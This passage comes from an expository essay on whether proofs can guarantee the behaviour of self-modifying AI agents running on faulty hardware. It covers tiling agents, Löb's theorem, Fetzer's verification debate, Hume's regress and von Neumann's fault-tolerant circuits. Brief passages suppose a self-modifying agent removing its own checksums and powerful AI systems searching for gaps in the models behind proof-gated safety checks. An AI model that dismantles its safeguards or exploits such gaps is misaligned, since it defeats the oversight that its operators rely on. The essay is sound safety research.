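The sum runs over every observation o′ the agent might make next, and multiplies the chance of o′ by the expected utility of the action the new policy then chooses. The star stands for an error in which the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer receives an observation and responds with the action its policy assigns to that observation. P′(\*) is the chance of such a breakdown, and EU′\* is the expected utility if one happens. This term covers faults that make the new checker accept an invalid proof or make the agent perform an action its policy did not choose.

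For example, suppose an agent will next see a red light with probability 0.3 or a green light with probability 0.699, and the boundary will break down with probability 0.001. A proposed self-modification would give the agent a new policy worth 0.5 after red and 0.9 after green. These two cases contribute 0.15 + 0.6291 = 0.7791 to the expected value. A breakdown adds between 0 and 0.001, depending on how bad it is, so the total is between 0.7791 and 0.7801. Without knowing anything about what happens after a breakdown, the agent can prove that the self-modification is at least as good as a fallback action worth 0.778, but not one worth 0.7795.

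Fallenstein and Soares give no value for P′(\*). Their proof does not need one, because it compares the new policy with always taking the new fallback action, and the breakdown term is the same in both cases and cancels. But they also assume the agent can prove that adopting the new policy and then taking its fallback action is at least as good as taking the old fallback action, and the breakdown term matters for that assumption. If the old fallback action leaves the agent on the same computer with the same risks, the assumption may be easy to satisfy. If the self-modification moves the agent to another computer, or installs a proposer that puts more strain on the memory, the agent needs an upper bound on P′(\*), which has to come from evidence about the hardware.

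The equation covers breakdowns after the self-modification, but the model has no term for a fault in the proof check that the agent must complete before it takes the action. The model can represent a faulty actuator, because EU can include the chance that a robot's arm jams when the agent tells it to move.

### Trust in a proof system and trust in a chip

Fallenstein and Soares are mainly concerned with a problem that would remain on perfect hardware. Before an agent adopts a new version of itself, it wants to show that the new version's actions will be good. It knows that the new version acts only if its checker accepts a proof. From there, it has to make two inferences:

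1. The checker accepted a proof of the statement, so the statement is provable.
2. The statement is provable, so it is true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, limits the second inference, from "S is provable" to "S". If a proof system of the usual strength can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S", it can also prove S. A system that could make this inference for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So an agent cannot use this argument to approve a new version of itself that relies on the same proof system.

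One partial solution is to give each new version a slightly weaker proof system. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts seven levels above standard set theory and can rewrite itself only seven times. For some kinds of statement, infinite sequences of proof systems remove this limit.

The hardware matters for the first inference. Fallenstein and Soares justify that inference from the new version's source code, and P′(\*) covers cases where the computer does not run the code as written. Running the checker on another computer makes only the first inference safer. A stronger proof system can help with the second inference but has no effect on faults in the chip.

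Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind the Silver processor, and colleagues used Botworld, a toy world in which they could check every detail, to try to work out one solution to the logical problem. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the groundwork and got a better idea of what a prototype agent would require. The difficulties were all logical, because a toy world has no unreliable chips unless someone includes them in the model.

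### An agent's own transistors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the logical problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so that the same design and goals repeat like tiles on a floor. Logic describes most of the physical world poorly. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) defends its use by arguing that self-modification will at first take place inside a computer chip. A chip is a highly deterministic environment because engineers spend energy to keep each bit clearly a 0 or a 1. This is also a hardware assumption, but it is weaker than the Gödel machine's axioms because "highly deterministic" leaves room for occasional errors.

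The paper also proposes a naturalistic principle that an agent should form beliefs about its own transistors as it does about any other object. If it would want evidence that a weather station's circuits work before relying on the station's readings, it should want the same for the circuits that check its proofs and drive its motors.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives an example in which an agent that reasons by logic alone treats proofs it checks itself differently from proofs checked elsewhere. The agent finds a theorem prover that uses the same axioms of arithmetic as it does, and establishes that the prover works correctly. The prover displays a useful lemma. The agent can prove that the lemma has a proof, but because of Löb's theorem it cannot in general conclude that the lemma is true. If it had checked the same proof itself, it would have used the lemma at once.

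Fallenstein's parable of the thesis advisor shows why some caution is reasonable. A young mathematician is sure of a surprising theorem because her advisor told her it was true, and she has checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has checked that the previous person is reliable, but nobody has proved the theorem. Fallenstein concludes that some quantity must decrease with each step back along such a chain, so that the chain ends with someone who proved the theorem. In a scheme based on an idea of Nik Weaver's, each prover displays a number with its lemma. A prover that copies a lemma marked 1,584 must mark it at least 1,585.

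The chain must end because of the numbers, but on real hardware any report in it may be wrong. If 1,585 reports each independently have a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance that all are right is about 20%. A reader commenting on the parable objected that even a tiny chance of error in the prover seemed to ruin both the problem and the solution. The person who replied conceded that a real agent would need probabilities to connect its proofs to a world in which other agents run on imperfect processors, but still expected agents to use deductive logic when reasoning about each other's source code.

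Another reader suggested that someone in the chain occasionally ask for the full proof. This is a good remedy for hardware faults because anyone who checks the full proof no longer depends on the earlier reports.

The same discussion includes a case in which an agent's own reasoning is hard to distinguish from someone else's. A program on a laptop proves a statement and writes to the disk that a proof exists. After the laptop restarts, the program reads the note, which a fault or another program could have written. A checker relies on its memory in the same way during a single check, when it reads back a result it stored a moment earlier. It could check that result again, but it would then have to rely on the second check, a regress that David Hume described for human reasoning.

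If an agent follows the naturalistic principle, its beliefs about its own hardware will be probabilistic. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's trust argument, which depends on monotonicity, a property of logic that probabilistic reasoning lacks. In a monotonic logic, adding premises to a valid proof never makes it invalid. So if a new version of the agent proves that an action is safe, the old version can rely on that result without knowing what else the new one has learned.

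Probabilities do not have this property, because new evidence can lower them. Suppose the new version opens a valve only if it is at least 99% sure that the valve will close again. A successful test last week makes it 99.5% sure. The old version also knows that the valve froze last night, which lowers the probability to 60%. The new version has reasoned correctly from its evidence, but the old version should not adopt its conclusion. So knowing that the new version will act only when it is 99% sure does not make the old version 99% sure that the action will be safe. Yudkowsky says the researchers could not yet describe a probabilistic version of the approach because of this non-monotonicity, and the paper leaves the problem open.

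A self-modifying agent could remove the checksums that protect its program from accidental changes, so it needs a reason to keep them. One reader of the post thought that the redundancy and checksums common in other critical systems were enough, and that research on self-modifying agents didn't need to address accidental changes. That is sensible advice for a program that cannot change itself.

### Ten thousand steps and a billion rewrites

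Yudkowsky is interested in proof because of how reliable it can remain over many steps. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes a 2005 message in which he argued that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the proof system is consistent, because the steps have no independent ways to fail.

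This is nearly right as a claim about logic. If rules of thumb are each correct 99.9% of the time, a chain of ten steps is entirely correct about 99% of the time, but a chain of ten thousand is entirely correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. In a valid proof, every step preserves truth, so true axioms guarantee a true conclusion however long the proof is. Yudkowsky's 2013 post more accurately requires the axioms to be true rather than only consistent. For example, the axiom that memory never fails is consistent but false of every real computer.

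When a computer checks the proof, each step is also a physical event. If each step has an independent chance q of going wrong without an alarm, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

which is close to nq when nq is small. For q = 10⁻¹⁵, that is 10⁻¹⁴ for ten steps and 10⁻¹¹ for ten thousand. Both are tiny, but the longer check is a thousand times as likely to contain an error.

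However, most of those errors would not cause a false acceptance. If the proof is valid, an error may cause a false rejection, but it cannot make the conclusion false. If the proof is invalid because of one bad step, an error can cause a false acceptance only by affecting the check of that step or something the checker has stored, such as the final verdict. A longer proof leaves the stored data exposed for longer, but the risk of false acceptance need not grow in proportion to the number of steps. The Gödel machine has less protection because it constructs its theorems as it goes, so an error at any step can add a false one.

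Yudkowsky wants to avoid a significant independent chance of catastrophe each time an agent rewrites itself. If each rewrite had an independent one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion rewrites would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total near 1%, the chance per rewrite would have to be about 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small to establish by ordinary testing. Risk doesn't accumulate this way if the rewrites are proved from the same axioms, because if those axioms are true, every rewrite has the proved property and the billionth adds no new logical risk.

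Hardware faults add new risk, but that risk depends more on elapsed time than on the number of rewrites. A computer making one rewrite per second would take about 32 years to make a billion. At a constant failure rate of 50 FIT (failures per billion hours), the upper figure Pickard gives for a megabyte of flip-flops, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 1.4%. If the same computer made all billion rewrites in a day, the chance would be about one in 830,000.

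Proof is not the only way to keep risk from accumulating. Another approach uses martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. Let X measure the condition of an agent on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. The agent takes only those actions after which the expected value of X is at least as high as it is now. (Strictly, this makes X a submartingale.) Since X is never more than 1, its expected value cannot exceed the probability that it is above 0. Therefore, at any later time t,

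probability of no catastrophe by t ≥ expected value of X at t ≥ starting value of X

An agent that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never having a catastrophe, no matter how many steps it takes. Individual steps can be risky as long as they bring enough benefit when they go well, such as information that makes later steps safer.

Critics object that this describes the goal without showing how to reach it. It does not specify what X measures or how an agent could know that an action meets the condition. Tests may not help much, because a self-modifying agent keeps encountering situations unlike those it was tested in. Defenders reply that the description at least suggests a rule for choosing actions, which would weigh each risk against the information gained. They add that some statistical methods do not require every test to come from the same conditions.

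Hardware faults make the condition harder to satisfy. If every step has at least a fixed chance δ of a fatal fault, the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so no positive starting value of X is possible. The agent would have to keep making fatal faults rarer. For example, if it halved the yearly chance every year, the total chance would never exceed twice the first year's.

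### Tiling theorems from 2025 onward

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study tiling for agents that use probabilities and maximize expected utility, which avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Under various assumptions, they prove that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They leave out hardware details, which they consider unimportant as long as the hardware is adequately guaranteed to run the software faithfully. Their model also assumes that every self-modification works, which they mention as a reason to doubt that their way of handling self-modification is the best one.

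Their fairness assumptions exclude hardware faults as well. The simplest one requires that an agent's expected utility depend only on its outward behavior, and not on details such as the kind of processor it uses. They give the example of a robot that changes its circuits with a soldering iron. For every such action, they imagine another in which the robot only pretends to use the iron. If the robot behaves the same afterwards in both cases, the two actions are equally good under this assumption.

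If the chip is failing, replacing it makes later errors less likely, while pretending to replace it does not, so the robot has a good reason to prefer the real modification. The theorems' fairness assumption does not hold in this case, so the case is not a counterexample to them. For the same reason, the theorems do not establish whether an agent on unreliable hardware would keep its own safeguards.

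A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes a different assumption by letting the agent be slightly wrong about how good its future choices will be. The error carries over to the final result without growing, but it remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. Hardware errors allow a similar bound. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and a fault changes what the agent does with probability δ, the fault changes expected utility by at most δ. However, learning more about a chip can improve the agent's estimate of δ without making the chip more reliable.

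## Arguments about whether proof can cover a physical machine

An agent can estimate how often its chip fails only from experience with chips. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that any claim about what a running program will do must also rest on experience, and concluded that program verification could not deliver what its founders had promised. His article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, and drew angry letters from people who verified programs for a living.

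### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Fetzer's main target was C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. Hoare had written in 1969 that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of running it in any given environment. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, objects that this confuses two kinds of thing. The argument has four steps:

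1. An algorithm is an abstract structure. Deduction can settle its properties conclusively.
2. A program on a computer is part of a physical system, and it causes things to happen there.
3. People learn how physical systems behave only through experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is a conclusive proof about an abstract structure, from relative verification, which can apply to a physical computer but is inconclusive. For example, the list program from the first section is absolutely certain to turn [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1] in the formal model, but we can be certain that a particular laptop will print [3, 2, 1] only if we assume that its memory and processor work.

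In a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They denied that the field aimed at an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, and pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware itself. Fetzer replied that Hoare had made such a claim, and that the hardware they had in mind was also a physical system. The second point still applies to verified processors such as Silver, whose theorem covers a circuit description, so the chip itself still has to be tested.

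Hoare's exact claim is less clear. The mathematician Richard Dudley noted in 1990 that a widely repeated version of the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". In a later passage, Hoare called computers mathematical machines and then admitted that all the actual evidence was against this.

Bevier, Smith and Young, three other verification researchers, granted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that in a model detailed enough to include the gates, the difference is too small to matter. They wrote that denying any connection between the physical gate and the mathematical one would mean denying that mathematics can usefully model anything physical. They saw verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions.

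Whether the difference is small enough depends on how many gates there are and how long they run. Suppose a chip has a billion gates, each operating three billion times a second, and each operation has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of going wrong. Then some gate goes wrong about every 33 seconds. Most of these errors might do no harm, but making a prediction about a long computation requires a measured error rate as well as a good model of a gate.

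Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the program prints 3 or does not print 3", every program meets it, even on a broken computer, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but such a specification is useless. If a specification rules out something the machine could physically do, the proof needs a premise about the machine.

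Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. At least one pioneer, McCarthy (1989), came close to that view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, which describes the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But McCarthy also lists machine failure as one reason a verified program may go wrong, and adds that we would be much better off if it were the usual reason.

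Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, what the team still tests. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes to be correct, unverified configurations, performance, and whether the specification matches what people intended. None of these tests is designed to find a chip that miscalculates. For other products, Paulson suggests testing for overheating and low-voltage attacks, but warns that testing a computer is not like test-driving a car. A short drive tells an experienced motorist a lot about how the car will handle a steep hill, whereas a computer can work well in tests and still fail under one very specific condition. Design mistakes in hardware, such as the Pentium's division error, can also cause failures of this kind.

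### A theorem about a model

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise offered a way to accept Fetzer's premises without sharing his pessimism, by treating verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer. If the model fits the real computer closely enough, the theorem corresponds to a fact about that computer. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but people can have good evidence that it does, as they do for models of the solar system.

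Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting that a model and the thing it models are different. Mathematicians do this harmlessly while working on a proof, but have to remember the difference once the proof is finished. Barwise thinks verification researchers sometimes appear to forget the difference, so their writings often don't make clear whether a theorem is about a model or a physical computer. He also thinks computers are easier to model than most physical things, because people designed them and understand how they work.

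A proof is still very useful on this view. Suppose a theorem covers every input, and the real computer matches the model throughout a run. Then the output is correct, so

probability of a correct output ≥ probability that the computer matches the model during the run

With the proof, a user no longer has to worry about mistakes in the program. The remaining question is how often the computer departs from the model, which people can study by measuring computers.

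Barwise requires only that a model fit in the normal circumstances of its use. Those circumstances are fairly easy to describe for particle strikes, for example as operation at sea level within a certain temperature range. They are harder to describe for Rowhammer, because whether a model of memory fits the chip depends on which programs are running.

### The four-color theorem and the computer that checked it

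A similar dispute had begun a decade earlier over the computer that checks a proof. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map on a plane so that no two neighboring regions share a color. In their 1976 proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken assumed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that the smallest five-color map cannot contain it. This contradiction proves that four colors are always enough.

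The computer calculation in the proof of the four-color theorem was too long for anyone to check by hand in a lifetime. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs the argument that Thomas Tymoczko drew from this in 1979. Mathematicians normally know a theorem a priori, which means they can justify it without observing the world. Here they had to trust a computer, based on empirical facts about computers. Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, or partly from experience, and that mathematics now included a kind of experiment.

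Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An unreliable check gives people reason to doubt the proof, but it doesn't turn the proof into an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the calculation had an empirical element, but saw nothing new in this, because calculations by people have one too. Dag Prawitz accepted that a theorem established only by computer is known a posteriori, and added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

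Georges Gonthier later removed much of the doubt about the program by producing a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. In *Formal Proof*, Hales calls it one of the most meticulously verified proofs in history. But Coq also runs on a physical processor, and Hales quotes Andy Grove, a former president of Intel, who had concluded that no microprocessor is ever perfect.

The philosopher Tyler Burge replied to Tymoczko's argument in 1998. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend Burge's view that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge from their program because it only automated ways of reasoning that people already use. A proof checker meets this standard, since each of its steps follows a rule that a person could apply. Duede and Davey think that opaque systems such as large language models do not provide a priori knowledge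 as easily.

Burge's wider theory makes the comparison with hardware closer. A person working through a long argument relies on memory to keep the earlier steps, and the reasons for them, available. A computer's memory does the same job during a proof check, and a flipped bit can make it fail.

Burge later changed his mind about a related question, whether a person can learn something purely a priori from another's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he had held that this was possible, even though hearing or reading the words requires perception. He came to regard this view as a large mistake that had seemed plausible only because it took the general reliability of perception for granted. The same reasoning seems to apply to someone who reads a theorem prover's verdict on a screen, and to an actuator that receives the verdict through a wire.

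Whether an agent's knowledge counts as a priori matters little when it is deciding whether to open a valve. Prawitz's distinction between the kind of justification and the degree of trust is more useful. A computer that errs once in 10¹⁵ checks is a better guide than a person who errs once in a hundred, even if only the person's knowledge counts as a priori.

### Hume's regress

David Hume had applied this kind of doubt to all reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section "Of scepticism with regard to reason", he grants that the rules of mathematics are certain, but says that the people who apply them make mistakes. He concludes that we should judge each proof partly by how often our reasoning has been right in the past, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

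Hume gives two examples of how people raise this probability. A mathematician becomes more confident of a proof each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve it, and most confident when scholars generally accept it. Merchants arrange their accounts so that mistakes show up, rather than relying only on the accountant's skill. Computer engineers use similar methods when they repeat a check, run it on other machines, or store data with check bits.

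He also argues that even a simple sum is uncertain. A long addition consists of many additions of two numbers. If each of these were perfectly certain, the total would be too, but nobody is perfectly certain of a long total. The uncertainty per step can be tiny, since a one-in-a-million chance of error at each of ten thousand steps gives about a 1% chance of error in the sum.

This argument applies directly to computers. Hume goes further and argues that our estimate of our own reliability is also a judgment that could be wrong, so we must correct for that too. The correction is another judgment that needs correcting, and so on forever. Hume thinks that each new doubt weakens the original belief, and that nothing finite can survive an infinite number of reductions. He concludes that if we followed the rules of reason consistently, we would end up with no belief at all.

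*Scepticism with regard to Reason* reports that David Stove considered this argument of Hume's one of the worst ever to impose itself on a man of genius. Thomas Reid also criticized it but agreed with Hume that reason cannot be used to defend reason.

Arithmetic shows where it goes wrong. Start with complete certainty, or a credence of 1, and let each doubt remove some fraction of what remains. If the fractions are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, the credence after n doubts is

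(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

The table shows four ways the doubts might continue after a first doubt of 1%.

| Later doubts | Credence after 10 doubts | After 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 1/2 of 1%, 1/3 of 1%, 1/4 of 1%, … | 0.971 | 0.949 | 0 |
| Each half the one before | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, by equal amounts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

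Hume's conclusion holds in the first two rows, although in the second it would take nearly 10³⁰ doubts to bring the credence down to a half. In the third row, all the doubts together remove less than 2%, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%. In general, if each fraction is less than 1, the credence stays above zero exactly when the fractions have a finite sum.

The objection in the fourth row is more basic. Suppose someone estimates that a checker is right 99% of the time, but thinks the true rate could equally well be 98.1% or 99.9%. The average is still 99%, so their confidence that the next answer is right should also stay at 99%. Being unsure of an estimate is therefore no reason by itself to reduce it, unless the estimate is 100%, which doubt can only lower.

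Hume thought that human nature keeps us from losing all our beliefs, because after one or two rounds of doubt the reasoning becomes strained and loses its influence on us. A computer has no such limit unless a programmer gives it one, so an agent's designers have to decide how the agent should treat doubts about its own estimates.

### Can a checker certify its own hardware?

The regress leaves a problem for an agent that needs extremely low error rates. Suppose an analysis gives a 10⁻¹² chance of a false acceptance, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻⁴. The overall chance is then about 10⁻⁶, a million times the original estimate. Errors in such a small estimate can't cancel out as they did around 99%, because the true figure can be far above 10⁻¹² but only slightly below it. Further doubts need not make the estimate much worse, but the agent cannot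 claim 10⁻¹² until it has much better evidence for the analysis.

The agent could get some of that evidence by testing its own processor, but how much it learns from a pass depends on how often a defective processor would also pass. Suppose one processor in a thousand is defective, and a working one always passes the test. If a defective processor passes its own test half the time, a pass reduces the chance of a defect to about one in 2,000. If a separate computer runs the test and catches 90% of defects, a pass reduces the chance to about one in 10,000. If the defect always makes the processor report success, passing its own test provides no evidence.

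Repeating the self-test may not help. If a defective processor had an independent 50% chance of failing the test each time, ten passes would reduce the chance of a defect to about one in a million. But if the test misses a permanent defect once, it will miss it again on the same inputs. Hume's mathematician had a similar reason to consult his friends, who might notice a mistake that he would keep overlooking.

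A proof that the processor works does not avoid this problem, because such a proof needs axioms about the hardware, and running the checker does not make them any more certain. McCarthy considered a related worry, that a program for verifying other programs would itself need verifying, and so on without end. He answered that it is practical for people to examine one widely used verifier very carefully, and worthwhile to have it check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this self-check is not conclusive, but argued that a bug is unlikely to be of just the kind that makes a verifier wrongly accept such a proof. That is plausible for many software bugs, but a hardware fault that leaves the bit holding the checker's verdict stuck at "accept" will make the checker accept every proof, including one of its own correctness.

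So the regress has to end in evidence from outside the computation, such as tests by other machines and records of how similar chips have failed. This agrees with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that an agent should judge its own transistors as it would any other object.

### Omohundro and Dickson on proofs about hardware

People debating AI safety took up the question again in 2024. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has worked with the physicist Max Tegmark on provably safe systems, wants infrastructure to refuse an AI's request unless the AI supplies a proof that the request obeys certain rules. He also wants proofs about the hardware, including proofs that it does not leak signals to an attacker's sensors. Andrew Dickson doubted that anyone would obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and expected at best guarantees about rough approximations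 over short periods.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers have precise models and know when those models apply. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean, and an AI designing a bridge could prove that its design follows them. The same approach would work for a circuit, but the proof would cover the design and not any particular chip.

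Knowing the laws of physics doesn't remove this limit. Another participant mentioned cosmic rays as an everyday case of very high energies, and Omohundro answered that extremely energetic ones are rare. But ordinary ones can flip a bit without breaking any known law. To prove that no particle will flip a bit during a calculation, someone would have to know the path of every particle on its way to the chip. Physics can instead provide a good estimate of how often such strikes happen.

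A critic of Omohundro's approach asked how anyone could prove that a ship would not lose power, as one did in 2024 before it destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. The critic argued that a proof from basic physics would be impossibly complicated, while a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. The critic saw no obviously correct level of detail between the two. Omohundro conceded that it is impossible in general to prevent physical failures, and said the aim was to put accurate bounds on their probability, limit the damage, and make it harder for attackers to cause them.

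With that concession, Omohundro's position on hardware is close to Barwise's. A proof can show that a design keeps the chance of failure below some limit, provided that its components fail no more often than measurements suggest. Dickson's doubts are then about the measurements and the models, and rowhammer gives them some support. Before researchers disclosed it, someone could have used a standard model of memory to prove that a program reading only its own data cannot change another program's data. The proof would have been valid, but its conclusion false for many chips on sale.

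Omohundro recognizes that powerful AI systems may search for gaps of this kind. He wants designers to be able to update their systems as knowledge improves, and infrastructure to detect attempts to push it beyond the conditions its models cover. A memory controller could detect rowhammer attempts by counting how often each row is activated, but only because researchers have already discovered what rapid activation does.

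## Mathematical results on computing reliably with faulty parts

Omohundro's revised aim was to prove a limit on the chance of failure when components fail at known rates. Mathematicians took up this problem in the early days of electronic computers, when vacuum tubes failed often. Von Neumann (1952) asked how reliable a machine can be if every part sometimes errs. His lectures on the question, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, were published in 1956.

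In his model, a machine consists of logic gates. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε every time it operates, independently of all other errors. Even remembering one bit is then difficult. If a gate stores a bit by feeding its output back into its input, the bit is still right after s cycles with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

For ε = 0.001, this is 57% after 1,000 cycles, little better than a coin toss. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) concludes that a computer must actively maintain whatever it stores. If all its parts are unreliable, it must do this in many places at once, which requires massive parallelism. A computer that works one step at a time needs at least one part that faults cannot affect.

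### A majority vote with an unreliable voter

Suppose three copies of a circuit compute the same bit, each copy is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent. A majority gate outputs the value that at least two copies give. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³. If the majority gate itself never errs, its output is therefore wrong with probability

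3η² − 2η³

For copies that are wrong 1% of the time, this is about 0.03%, an improvement of more than thirty times.

Von Neumann's majority gate also errs, with probability ε. Its output is wrong if most of its inputs are wrong and it works properly, or if most are right and it errs. Adding the two cases gives

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η and ε both 0.01, η′ is 0.0103, so three copies and a voter are slightly less reliable than a single copy. With a voter that errs once in a million operations, η′ is again about 0.0003. Voting is worthwhile only if the voter is much more reliable than the copies.

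The whole arrangement can serve as one of three copies in a larger arrangement, where another majority gate compares the outputs. The table shows what happens over several rounds if the original copies are wrong 10% of the time.

| Rounds of voting | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.139 | 0.309 |
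| In the limit | 0.0103 | 0.146 | 0.5 |

In the last column the output eventually becomes pure chance. To see where this begins, suppose η is just below one half, at ½ − d. The formula then gives an error rate of about ½ − 1.5(1 − 2ε)d, so each vote multiplies the distance from pure chance by 1.5(1 − 2ε). This factor is greater than 1 only if ε is less than 1/6. If the gates err more often than that, repeated voting destroys information. If they err less often, the error rate settles at

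η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

which is about ε + 3ε² for small ε.

Von Neumann explains that this limit is never below ε because a single gate produces the final output, and the machine cannot be more reliable than that gate. In a proof-gated agent, the last gate might be the one that switches on a motor. If that gate wrongly switches the motor on once in a billion operations, no voting or proof earlier in the system can make the motor safer than that.

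The threshold of 1/6 applies only when all three inputs should be the same. In an ordinary calculation, gates combine different signals, and the errors in those signals add up. Von Neumann proved that a circuit can still control its errors if it votes after every step, but his construction requires ε to be below 0.0073. Each additional step also triples the number of gates, so 160 consecutive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates.

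### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's more economical method replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires, and each gate with N gates that take their inputs from randomly paired wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

Errors would still build up from one step to the next, so after each step the signal passes through two more layers of gates that restore it. A gate in these layers is off only when both of its inputs are on. Suppose 90% of the wires in a bundle are on. In the first layer, both inputs are on for 81% of the gates, so only 19% of the outputs are on. In the second layer, both inputs are on for just 3.6% of the gates, so 96.4% of the outputs are on. In the same way, a bundle with 10% of its wires on leaves the second layer with 2% on. (These figures leave out the restoring gates' own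 errors.)

This works if ε is below about 0.0107. For ε = 0.005, a step goes wrong about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, but only about three times in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors. He thought this impractical with the components of his day. However, adding 25% more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

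With bundles, no single gate limits the reliability of the output, as long as the output can remain a bundle. If one gate has to turn 14,000 wires into a single command, the system is again no more reliable than that gate. Some physical devices can avoid this limit by responding to many wires together.

The calculations also depend on errors being independent. The random pairing helps, because if a wire's signal kept returning to the same gate, the gate could preserve its own mistake indefinitely. But it does not help if a failing power supply affects all the wires. Von Neumann called a constant, independent ε unrealistic, since a gate's error rate may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and may differ between gates. He did not attempt the more complicated analysis.

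### Programs that survive any single fault

Software can also vote, by doing each calculation three times on an ordinary processor. One such system, SWIFT-R, made programs only 36% slower on average, because its compiler scheduled the extra instructions efficiently. But an early version of SWIFT, a related compiler, removed all the redundancy it had added, because compilers routinely eliminate repeated calculations.

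Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the program gives the right answers when there are no faults. A compiler proof like CakeML's would not rule it out either, because on the perfect machine in the theorem, one copy behaves exactly like three. Carbin explained in an interview (Muehlhauser 2014, *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing*) that compilers have traditionally assumed that all instructions are equally reliable. If some are less reliable than others, replacing one sequence of instructions with another can change how reliable the program is.

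Walker, Mackey and colleagues (2006), in *Static Typing for a Faulty Lambda Calculus*, prevent this with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check before the program runs. Each copy of a value has a color (red, green or blue), and the program may compute a value only from values of the same color. Suppose a program sets x to 2 and prints x + x. It stores three copies of x, adds each to itself, and prints the majority result. If a fault changes the red x to 7, the red sum becomes 14, but the green and blue sums are still 4, so the program prints 4. If a compiler merged the three sums into one, that sum would have to be three colors at once, and the type checker would reject the program.

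They proved that if a program passes this check, and its three copies agree at every vote in a run without faults, then no single fault can change what it prints. The fault may happen at any moment and turn any one value into any other. The copies must agree because the rules allow a vote among "true", "true" and "false", where one fault can change the outcome, so the compiler has to make sure that all three copies compute the same thing.

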